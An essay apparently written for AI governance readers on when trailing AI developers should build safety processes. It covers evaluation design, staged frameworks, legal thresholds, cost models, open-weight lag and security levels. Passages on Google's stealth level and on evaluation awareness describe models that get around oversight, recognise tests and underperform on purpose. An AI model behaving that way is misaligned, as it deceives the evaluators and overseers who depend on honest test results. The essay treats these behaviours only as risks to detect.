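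This kind of work tends to pile up. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2026), credit a 2018 study by Rae and colleagues with naming this "safety clutter", the accumulation of procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make operations safer. It builds up through duplication, when several activities serve the same purpose; generalization, as when office staff have to follow rules meant for dangerous field work; and over-specification, when a simple precaution becomes a long procedure. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one. Accidents and outside pressure often prompt additions, but organizations rarely have an occasion to ask what they could drop.

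A trailing firm that adopts a leader's whole safety framework could easily take on unnecessary work. It might run nearly the same cyberattack test three times, for its own policy, a large customer and a regulator. It might also apply rules meant for dangerous models to a customer-service chatbot, and require a twenty-page risk assessment before each minor update.

Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall, and Provan and Rae told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a big difference. Rae and Provan add that a firm may need safety work to convince others that it is doing enough, because otherwise it couldn't stay in business. How much formal systems reduce harm has to be measured, but the theory gives good reason to expect that a safety team will drift toward producing documents if it never sees results.

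### A test with only one likely result

Suppose a trailing firm runs a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology every quarter. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and the firm has set its alarm threshold at 60%. The model scores 27%, then 26%, then 29%. Each time, an evaluator spends two weeks on the test and the report, the chief executive signs it, and the sales team tells customers that the model has passed another dangerous-capability evaluation.

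When a firm tests a model that everyone there knows will score badly, it learns nothing about its safeguards, because the test doesn't involve them. The firm still doesn't know whether a determined user can get around the model's refusals, whether the filters catch harmful answers, or whether anyone would really stop a release.

The firm hasn't even learned whether its evaluation works well. Suppose each quarter's model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. A careful evaluation would catch nine out of ten dangerous models and a sloppy one only three out of ten, and neither ever raises a false alarm. The careful evaluation will then give a clean result 99.1% of the time and the sloppy one 99.7%. If the firm initially thinks its evaluation is equally likely to be careful or sloppy, three years of clean quarterly results should raise its estimate that the evaluation is sloppy only from 50% to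 about 52%. Its managers will probably have drawn the opposite lesson, that the team must know what it is doing.

The firm could stop running the test and save eight weeks of the evaluator's time each year, or it could change the test. For example, it could give the same test to a much stronger open-weight model, which should score far higher. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the evaluation. To practice on safeguards, the firm could train its model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as baking bread, and pay outsiders to try to get a recipe out of it. The team can learn from both exercises because it can fail at them.

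Raheemy and colleagues ran three focus groups with safety practitioners and visited 11 construction sites. They distinguished "pure clutter", which has little value however people do it, from "conditional clutter", which is useful work spoiled by bad design or bad use. The quarterly weapons test looks like conditional clutter, because a firm could redesign it. But some firms won't want to, because a test that the team can fail sometimes produces an embarrassing report, which Meyer and Rowan would expect managers to avoid. Compliance theater is therefore a good argument for waiting at firms that mainly want something to show customers, but not at firms willing to find faults in their own work.

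### What a follower can copy

A firm that waits can use whatever the leaders have published by then. METR has released a template framework into the public domain, with example language and placeholders, so a small firm could probably adapt it in a few days. Waiting can also save money on methods. If a leading firm spends a year developing a test and then finds that it doesn't work, a firm that waited can skip that year.

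Cotra's account supports part of this. AI companies find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information with competitors in private, so they mostly learn about one another's work from what they publish. Cotra often talks to researchers at these companies who read other firms' papers and risk reports to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring. But the reports generally leave out much of the detail that would help. To learn from another firm's method, researchers need enough detail to replicate it on their own systems and see whether it works there.

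A firm can copy another firm's safety document without learning the skills needed to carry it out. A leading firm might report that it retrained a copy of its model to stop refusing before it ran a weapons test. It might not describe its failed attempts, or how its evaluators could tell when the retraining had damaged the model's knowledge. A follower trying this for the first time could damage its own model, get a low score and mistake that for evidence that the model is safe. Meyer and Rowan noticed something similar in other fields, where organizations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but can differ a great deal in what they actually do.

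Waiting would become a better strategy if the leading firms published more. Cotra wants outside investigators to share as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, partly so that companies can learn from one another. Firms that waited could then avoid more of the early mistakes, though they would still need staff who had tried the methods themselves.

### Rules that staff learn to ignore

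An engineer who has to fill in a weapons-risk form for a model that can barely do chemistry will correctly conclude that the form is pointless. If the firm still uses the same form two years later for a much stronger model, the engineer will be used to filling it in without thinking.

Some evidence for this comes from other workplaces. Provan told the inspectors about field staff at one company who said they would "only ever report things that we can't hide". He explained that people who expect criticism whenever they depart from a rule start to do the bare minimum. Raheemy and colleagues also cite research in which excessive requirements made workers frustrated and cynical about safety. But they say more evidence is needed to show that clutter causes serious injuries, and their study covers construction sites, where the work is very different from training AI models.

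Waiting doesn't necessarily produce better rules. If organizations usually add safety work after accidents or outside pressure, a firm that waits for a frightening test result will probably write its rules in a hurry, and they may be just as cluttered as rules written early. A firm that starts early has time to drop rules that turn out to be useless, though someone has to make a point of doing it. It also has to choose carefully, because Raheemy and colleagues warn that organizations can weaken real protections by cutting too broadly.

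A firm that waits also has to decide what to tell the public. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations without the expected structures are more exposed to charges of negligence, so firms are under pressure to publish something, and those that signed the Seoul commitments have promised to. If a firm publishes a framework that describes evaluators and committees it doesn't have, its policy is decoupled from its practice from the first day, which is the theater that waiting was supposed to avoid. It can instead say that it has no such process yet and name the result that would make it build one, as Magic did with a score on a coding test.

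## The case for building in stages

A firm has already started planning in stages if it has named the test result that would make it build a safety process. Under the middle position, a firm goes further and sorts the work, starting some of it at once and postponing the rest.

A firm can decide which parts of a safety process to build first by considering how long each part takes to build and whether it will still be useful if models, threats and laws turn out differently from what the firm expects. The firm should start now on parts that are slow to build and useful in any case, because waiting loses time and starting carries little risk. It can usually wait on parts that it could build quickly or whose details it would have to guess.

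The case for building in stages accepts that staff and authority take time to develop, as supporters of building early argue, and that evaluation methods will keep changing, as supporters of waiting argue. METR's template for trailing firms is staged, as are parts of Microsoft's and Google's frameworks, but none of the three fully sets out which processes to build early and which to leave until later.

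### Sorting the work

Applied to six common parts of a safety process, the two questions give roughly these answers:

| Part of the process | How slow is it to build? | Will it stay useful? | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security | Slow, especially once other systems depend on the old setup | Yes, and it also protects customer data | Now |
| Incident reporting | Quick to set up, slow to become a habit | Yes, though legal deadlines differ | Now, with a simple log |
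| Named decision-maker | Quick to appoint, slow to gain authority | Yes | Now |
| Cheap screening tests | Quick | Partly: tests go out of date, but a record of scores doesn't | Now, because they show when to do the rest |
| Expert-run weapons trials | Slow, because suitable experts are scarce | Partly: the tasks depend on the model | Find the experts now, run trials when a screening test calls for them |
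| Defenses against state attackers | Very slow and expensive | Uncertain | Keep the option open now, build when forecasts show a need |

Screening tests are an exception to the rule. A firm could set them up in a week, so it wouldn't need to start early just to have them ready in time, but without them it won't know when its models require the other safety processes.

There is some evidence that governance belongs in the early group. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks and calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry. For risk governance, that figure was 75%, while the median company scored 20%. For risk analysis and evaluation, it was only 39%, and the median was 17%. The paper suggests that companies can borrow governance from other industries, whereas risk analysis for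 AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. If so, a trailing firm can copy good governance today but has no good example of risk analysis to follow.

Defenses against state attackers are the hardest to schedule, because they are slow to build and a firm may never need them. How much security a firm needs depends partly on which dangerous ability its models develop first. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google uses security levels based on a scale from RAND, a research organization. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends a level meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues that anything higher would probably slow innovation too much, since defenders can automate their work too. For models that substantially speed up AI research, it recommends the next level up.

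A firm can build safeguards in stages. Microsoft expects its most dangerous future models to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. A trailing firm doesn't need to buy these now, but before signing a five-year contract for data-center space, it can ask whether the site would allow such limits later.

### Microsoft's leading-indicator tests

Microsoft develops many models, some built for speed or low cost, and running a full evaluation on each would waste a lot of expert time. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) therefore begins with a less intensive screen, called a leading-indicator assessment.

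The screen uses benchmarks for six abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities, which are not dangerous in themselves, as precursors because it believes a model needs some of them before it can help much with a weapon or a cyberattack. It calls such benchmarks the most useful early sign currently available and intends to move toward direct tests of dangerous abilities as those tests improve.

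To qualify, a benchmark must measure an advanced ability rather than a business application, and contain enough questions to allow for random variation in a model's answers. The best models must also typically score below 70% on it, because a test that models have nearly mastered can't measure much further progress. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 97% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, so even a far better successor could gain only three points. The model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

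A trailing firm doesn't need to copy this rule exactly. If the leading models score 90% on a test and its own model scores 40%, the firm can still use the test to measure how fast it is catching up.

Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), when pre-training ends, after later training, and before release. It repeats the screen at least every six months. It also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it retrains with more than a third of the computing power used to make the model.

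If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft moves to a deeper assessment. Evaluators test directly for dangerous abilities, draw out the model's full ability, and consider how much it adds to what people can already do with open-weight models. They then rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model would rate medium if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known biological threat, and high if it gives meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science education. Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium with its usual safeguards. If the rating is high or critical, it must add protections and test again, and it must pause if it can't bring the rating down.

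Security doesn't wait for these results. Every model that enters the screen gets baseline protection, and Microsoft adds more if the ratings are high.

Microsoft's deeper, more expensive assessment is still only partly ready. The company tracks loss of control as a danger but has no risk levels for it yet, and is still researching how to test for it before release. A model could therefore trigger the deeper assessment before Microsoft has settled what the loss-of-control part should contain.

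### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

Microsoft screens its models to decide which ones to examine more closely. Google has added a later stage for models that are somewhat dangerous but not yet catastrophically so.

Google built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, where the harm would be significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which Google updated to cover the change, describes the purpose as spotting less extreme risks sooner.

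Google tracks two levels so far. A model reaches the first if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack causing significant harm. The second concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out relevant facts about where it is running. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including from its own staff's use of the model, and may start monitoring the model's written reasoning.

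Tracked levels differ from the alert thresholds Google already had. An alert threshold sits slightly below a critical level. A model that crosses one may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google investigates and prepares a response, or moves the threshold if the model turns out to be a long way from danger. Placing a model at a tracked level means Google has found it already dangerous to some degree. Google must then judge the risk left after safeguards to be acceptable before it releases the model widely. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a reviewable argument that the severe risk is now acceptably low.

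*Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a cheaper model in the Gemini family, gives an early example of the system in use. Google DeepMind found that the model reached no tracked or critical level. But in tests on weapons, some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every step of both scenarios, so Google DeepMind decided that it had crossed the alert threshold for the critical level. The average results were modest, and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

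The newer, lower level therefore gave no warning here, while the older alert did. These results are consistent, because an alert is supposed to go off early and a tracked level requires a firmer finding. They suggest that a trailing firm choosing between the two should set up the alert first. A tracked level is more useful for practicing decisions, because somebody has to decide whether a model that reaches it is safe to release, at a point where a mistake would do less damage.

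A firm that copied the levels would also have to define them better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, praises the levels as good practice that other leading companies should consider. But it points out that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain the difference. It also finds the stealth level vague, and says the governance section doesn't identify who can block a release.

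Google deliberately leaves some safeguards until late. It may choose specific protections only when a model reaches a tracked or critical level, because it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will require. Google can wait because it has a large security organization and safeguards already running on earlier models. A trailing firm with four safety staff would have to choose its protections and build most of them at the same time.

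### What the law requires, and when

Laws also work in stages, but lawmakers mostly set the stages by a company's size and spending. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later retraining. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. The law, as quoted by METR, requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

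If two firms each train a model with 2×10²⁶ operations, but one has $600 million in revenue and the other $80 million, only the first must have a framework. Both must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their frontier models. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. A firm with a working incident log could meet either state's deadline, so reporting belongs in the early group even though the rules differ.

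The limits on which companies SB 53 covers may still change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists the question of which companies to cover among the choices California faces.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's developer then owes extra safety duties, so a trailing firm that sells in Europe may owe duties there well before it owes any in California. Companies can meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways and ask the EU's AI Office for support, such as help arranging outside evaluation, but they must still manage the risk.

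The European rules also apply before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, outlines a possible schedule. The developer starts assessing risk when pre-training begins. It runs light tests at set points, such as every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. It does a full assessment before putting the model on the market and repeats it at least every six months for its most capable models.

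A firm with weaker models has fewer requirements to meet under this schedule. It can skip the six-monthly assessment if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that evaluators have already assessed. It can also skip the main security requirements if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. But the Code requires every signatory to define at least one level of risk that its model has not yet reached, so even a firm with a harmless model has to plan for a more dangerous one.

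Legal triggers are easier for a firm to anticipate than capability thresholds. A firm knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before the run starts, and its finance team can forecast when revenue will pass $500 million. Nobody can forecast as confidently when a model will become useful to a bioterrorist.

But computing power and revenue are poor measures of danger. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year. Two years later, a trailing firm could reach the same ability with about 3.3×10²⁵ operations. Its model would be well below the American limits, though still above the European one. Microsoft's framework has a version of this problem. In February 2026 the company aligned the framework's scope with these laws, so apart from heavily retrained models, the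 company promises the screen only for models that the laws already cover.

### Triggers that come too late

METR's example framework shows that a trigger may leave little time for the postponed work. One of its risk levels is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must have strong protection against theft in place before it develops such a model, but can add identity checks on customers any time before release. If the firm discovers at the end of training that its model has reached this level, it has already missed the deadline for the theft protection.

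Models can quickly reach a trigger that looks distant. When Magic set its trigger at 50% on LiveCodeBench, a leading model of mid-2024 scored just under that. Two years later, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on version 6 of the test. Scores on different versions aren't strictly comparable, but Microsoft AI describes this model as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which was not the best model available. A trailing firm that had considered a 50% score remote would have had perhaps a year or two to prepare.

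Defenders of staging can reply that if a trigger comes too late, the firm should set a lower one, like the buffer thresholds in the UK guide. The size of the buffer would depend on how long the firm needs to prepare, and the firm would have to accept some false alarms. A false alarm leads to a deeper evaluation of a harmless model, which is much cheaper than an unplanned halt. Google makes some allowance for this by testing more often or moving its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety margin. Microsoft's framework is less reassuring because it gives no score at which a model counts as having frontier capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The same advice would suit a trailing firm, because its managers will find it harder to dispute a number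 than a word like "frontier".

### Tests that miss dangerous models

The initial screen also limits how well the deeper evaluation can work. If the screen catches 80% of the models that need a deeper evaluation, and that evaluation catches 90% of the dangerous models it tests, the two together catch only 72%. Running the screen four times would catch more than 99% of the models that need a deeper evaluation if each run were independent. But repeated runs use much the same benchmarks, so a screen that misses a model once will probably miss it again.

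A model that is dangerous in a narrow field could go undetected. For example, a firm might retrain a modest model on specialist biology data using 2% of the original computing power. The model's scores in reasoning and software engineering would barely change, and the retraining would fall far below Microsoft's one-third threshold. The repeat assessment every six months might not reveal the problem either, because it measures general abilities.

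Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash can tell when it is in a testing environment, although it couldn't get around the restrictions there. The weapons risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A cheap automated screen is probably worse at catching this behavior than a team of experts who can change their approach partway through.

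A firm can check whether its screen misses dangerous models by giving the deeper evaluation to a few models that passed. If one turns out to be more dangerous than expected from its scores, the firm should lower the score that triggers the deeper evaluation or add a test for the ability the screen missed. It can also send any model trained on specialist biology or hacking data straight to the deeper evaluation, whatever its general scores. These checks add back some of the work that screening saves, but a small firm that trains two or three models a year could manage them.

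### When "later" becomes never

A firm that postpones safety work may never do it. When a promising model requires the work, the firm will have a strong reason to reinterpret its commitment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse what they call a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its policy. Firms also fall behind on smaller commitments, such as publishing safety reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without the safety report that critics said it had publicly committed to. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a summary of its safety results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not yet the full report.

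Trailing firms can also argue against adding safeguards on the grounds that stronger models are already on sale. Google's framework lets the company consider whether similar public models have weaker safeguards, and accept lower security if that matches what other companies apply. Under clauses like these, a firm that usually trails its competitors could postpone safeguards because its models were too weak to need them, then skip them because another firm had already released a stronger model.

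Supporters of staging can answer that a firm should attach a date, a budget and a person to each postponed task, as well as a test score. Anthropic's Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, serves a similar purpose. California can also penalize the largest companies for breaking their own published frameworks. Most trailing firms with revenue below $500 million don't face that penalty, so they need commitments that are hard to undo. For example, a contract that reserves a biosecurity group's experts for next spring is harder to forget than a sentence in a policy, and the firm loses its deposit if it cancels.

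## Preparation time compared with warning time

Say a firm needs L months to prepare a safety process and has W months of warning before a capability threshold. If it starts building only when it sees a clear sign that the threshold is near, it will be unready for L minus W months after the threshold.

Much of the dispute about timing is about how long preparation takes and how much warning a firm will get. Those who favor building early assume that preparation takes a long time and that warning will be short. Those who favor waiting assume either that a firm can prepare quickly by copying others or that most early work will have to be redone. Building in stages makes sense if some parts of the process take much longer to prepare than others. The best timing also depends on what the process costs, what a month of delay costs, and how likely the firm is to reach a threshold.

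### A worked example

A hypothetical firm needs 18 months to prepare a safety process and gets 6 months of warning. It loses $20 million in profit for each month its new model is delayed. The process costs $18 million to build and $1 million a month to maintain. The monthly cost has to cover practice as well as salaries, because staff may lose skills they don't use. Methods change, so a firm that builds early will later have to rebuild half of the process for $9 million.

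Suppose the firm's model would reach the threshold in month 30, with a clear sign in month 24. A firm that waited would start building in month 24 and finish in month 42. It would hold its model back for 12 months, at a cost of $240 million. A firm that started in month 0 would finish in month 18, then pay $12 million to keep the process going until month 30. Both firms pay $18 million to build the process, but with upkeep and $9 million for rebuilding, starting early costs $21 million more.

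If the models never reach the threshold, the firm that waited spends nothing, while the early firm spends $18 million on building the safety processes and, if it abandons them in month 30, $12 million on upkeep.

| | Threshold arrives | Threshold never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Start early | $39 million | $30 million |
| Wait | $258 million | $0 |

The table assumes that an early start avoids the whole delay, which may be too generous. Let e be the share of the delay that it avoids, and p the chance that the threshold arrives. In millions of dollars, the firm expects to save 240ep by starting early. It expects to pay an extra 21p + 30(1 − p). On financial grounds alone, it should start early if

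240ep > 21p + 30(1 − p)

which is the same as p > 30 ÷ (240e + 9). If an early start avoids all of the delay (e = 1), the firm should start early when the chance of reaching the threshold is above 12%. If it avoids only a quarter (e = 0.25), the break-even chance is 43%.

Rebuilding could lower e even at a competent firm. If rebuilding half of the process takes nine months, and the firm learns what to change only when the warning comes, it will finish three months late, which makes e 0.75 and the break-even chance 16%. A firm whose early work was mostly compliance theater would have an e near zero. If e is below about 0.09, starting early loses money even if the threshold is certain to be reached, because the firm spends an extra $21 million to avoid about a month of delay.

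### When the answer changes

If preparation takes no longer than the warning time (L ≤ W), waiting causes no delay, so starting early saves nothing and costs the firm $21 million or $30 million. A firm can make this comparison separately for each part of the process. It can wait for the warning before installing a filter that takes two months, but it needs to start a two-year security program earlier.

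The firm won't know W in advance, though, and relying on the average can mislead it. Suppose preparation takes 12 months and the warning is equally likely to be 3 months or 21. The average warning is also 12 months, but a firm that waits for the warning has a 50% chance of being nine months late. Being nine months early in the other case doesn't make up for that, so the expected delay is 4.5 months, which would cost $90 million at the same $20 million a month.

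The worked example also assumes that an unready firm holds its model back, as some do. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A firm that can sell limited access in this way loses less than the full $20 million a month by waiting.

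If the firm instead releases the model before its safeguards are ready, it loses no sales, and other people bear the risk. Suppose each month on the market without adequate safeguards carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $20 billion. The expected harm is $20 million a month, the same as the cost of delay in the original example. The break-even chance for society as a whole is therefore still 12%.

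If the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits for example, waiting costs it $24 million instead of $240 million. It then has a financial reason to start early only if it is at least 91% sure of reaching the threshold. If the probability is between 12% and 91%, early preparation is worthwhile for society but not for the firm. Making the firm liable for more of the harm would close this gap in incentives, but reducing L or improving forecasts would not.

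### How far behind the trailing firms are

Warning time is hard to observe directly. The usual substitute is how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar gaps. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

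Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses the research group's own index of capabilities, gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months for models since January 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete and estimates a similar lag of about 4.4 months.

The gap looks somewhat longer for cyberattacks, which many capability thresholds cover. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

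The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

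The gap has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI's model, released in October, matched one Anthropic released in June.

These estimates suggest a gap of roughly three to seven months. If W equaled that gap, the firm in the worked example would be 11 to 15 months late, and its break-even chance would be 10% to 13%. Where W falls in that range matters little when preparation takes 18 months, but it determines whether the firm can wait when preparation takes five.

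### Why a gap is only a proxy for warning

Being behind the leader gives a company advance warning only if somebody notices that the leader's model is dangerous and says so. Suppose the leader's model crosses a threshold in January, and a company six months behind will cross it in July. If the leader reports the danger in March, the follower has four months to prepare. If the leader had announced the previous September that its models were getting close, an attentive follower would have had ten months.

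Measuring from release dates also misses some of the follower's risk. Raschka counts Kimi's lag from November 4, when its weights became public, but Moonshot AI had released the model in October and must have had it internally before that, when thieves could have copied it. The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

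Raschka points out that leading firms may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap between leaders and followers may be longer than the public one. The extra time doesn't help a follower much, because it can't take warning from a model it doesn't know about.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions but only four to six months behind on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. AISI's estimates may slightly overstate the gap, because it made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability.

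A firm that is behind overall can also be ahead in one dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 was therefore ahead on one of the skills an attacker would need, even though it was six or seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined cyber index. A firm whose threshold depends on that skill gets no warning from watching the leaders.

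Past gaps also don't show how soon followers will match a sudden jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of the gap did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Followers did keep pace this time, with Kimi matching Mythos 5 by the end of the year.

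All these figures describe the best open-weight models. Many trailing firms are further behind and have more time, but they can lose it quickly. A firm two years behind can download a model that is three months behind and continue training it. It wouldn't need to protect the original weights, which anyone can already get, but it would have to check whether its own training had added a dangerous ability. Stolen know-how could have a similar effect. In a report on protecting the techniques that improve AI systems, RAND warns that theft or leakage could compress years of progress.

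### Setting an earlier alarm

A firm can also get warning from its own models by setting a buffer threshold below the main one, as the UK guide suggests. It can use the models' rate of improvement to decide how low to set the buffer. If a measure of ability doubles every D months, a buffer threshold of S gives D × log₂(T/S) months of warning before the model reaches the main threshold, T.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimates that D is 5.7 months for cyberattacks. The firm worked with ten professional security experts and used METR's measure of task length, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models at the time had a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks.

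An alarm set at four hours gives one doubling, or 5.7 months, of warning before models reach the eight-hour hacking level in METR's example framework. The 18 months of preparation in the worked example would take a little over three doublings, so the firm would have to set the alarm at about 54 minutes. The Lyptus study also found a slower doubling time of 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019. At that pace, an alarm at about two and a quarter hours would be early enough.

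A firm can therefore get more warning by setting its alarm lower, but it would be acting on weaker evidence. The best open-weight models have almost certainly passed the 54-minute mark, so developers who set the alarm there would have to start preparing now, as supporters of early preparation recommend. The calculation also assumes steady growth, and a model that improves suddenly between two training runs may pass the alarm level and the threshold at once.

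### How long security takes to build

In a report based on interviews with about 30 experts, RAND (2024) set out the five security levels on which Google bases its own.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor sign-in, access logs, basic training for staff |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on central servers, outside security reviews |
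| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The first two levels are fairly quick to reach. A firm gets much of SL1 by using modern cloud providers, and SL2 consists mainly of applying good industry practice everywhere. The experts largely agreed on what these levels require but disagreed about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

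The work gets much slower from SL3 upward. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, stressed that this was a personal estimate. If it was right, some of the industry's richest firms had not fully reached the middle of the scale nearly two years after the first safety framework. Anthropic took about 20 months to go from its first policy to its level 3 protections, which suggests 18 months is a reasonable guess for a demanding program.

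Reaching SL5 takes years. RAND wrote in 2024 that this was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years, and preferably in one or two. By March 2026 the task force was aiming for 2028 or 2029. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the White House coordinate a security effort over two to three years, partly to make SL5 possible.

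Money can speed up only some of this preparation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the slowest items, such as secure buildings and specialized hardware. AI chips, for example, would need new security features that take chipmakers years to develop, so a lab has to request them while the chips are still being designed. Staff vetting is another bottleneck. Thiergart considers American government clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also depends heavily on foreign staff.

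The task force wants labs to prepare the slow parts of SL5 now, rather than adopt all of it immediately, so that they could switch it on within six months of deciding to. In the model's terms, a lab would spend money now to cut L from several years to six months, about as long as the warning a close follower might get. If the lab never needs SL5, it will have paid only for the preparation. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, but it similarly advises firms that must climb several levels in a few years to start the slowest measures of the higher levels in parallel.

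A trailing firm may not need the higher security levels for some time. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research but only SL2 for models that could help poorly resourced people make weapons, partly because such people are unlikely to be skilled thieves. A firm approaching the weapons threshold might therefore finish its security work within six months of a warning, though hiring evaluators might take longer. But a firm approaching the research threshold would need to have started years before the warning.

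### Copying the leaders

A firm that follows others can save time on design. RAND's security levels come with lists of measures, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as additions to a catalog of security controls that the US government publishes. A firm that uses the catalog can see from the draft what else SL5 would require, without hiring a team to work it out.

Followers can also benefit from the leaders' bargaining power. A small developer is unlikely to persuade a chipmaker to redesign its products, but if the largest labs succeed, the small developer can buy the same chips a few years later. The same may happen with data centers built for high security. This makes waiting more attractive for expensive infrastructure, provided the leaders create the market.

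Copying saves less time on the parts of a process that depend on a firm's own people. Suppose the 18 months in the worked example consist of four months for deciding what to build, six for writing and connecting software, and eight for hiring, vetting and rehearsing. If copying cuts the time for deciding what to build to one month, L falls from 18 months to 15. With six months of warning, the firm would still be nine months late.

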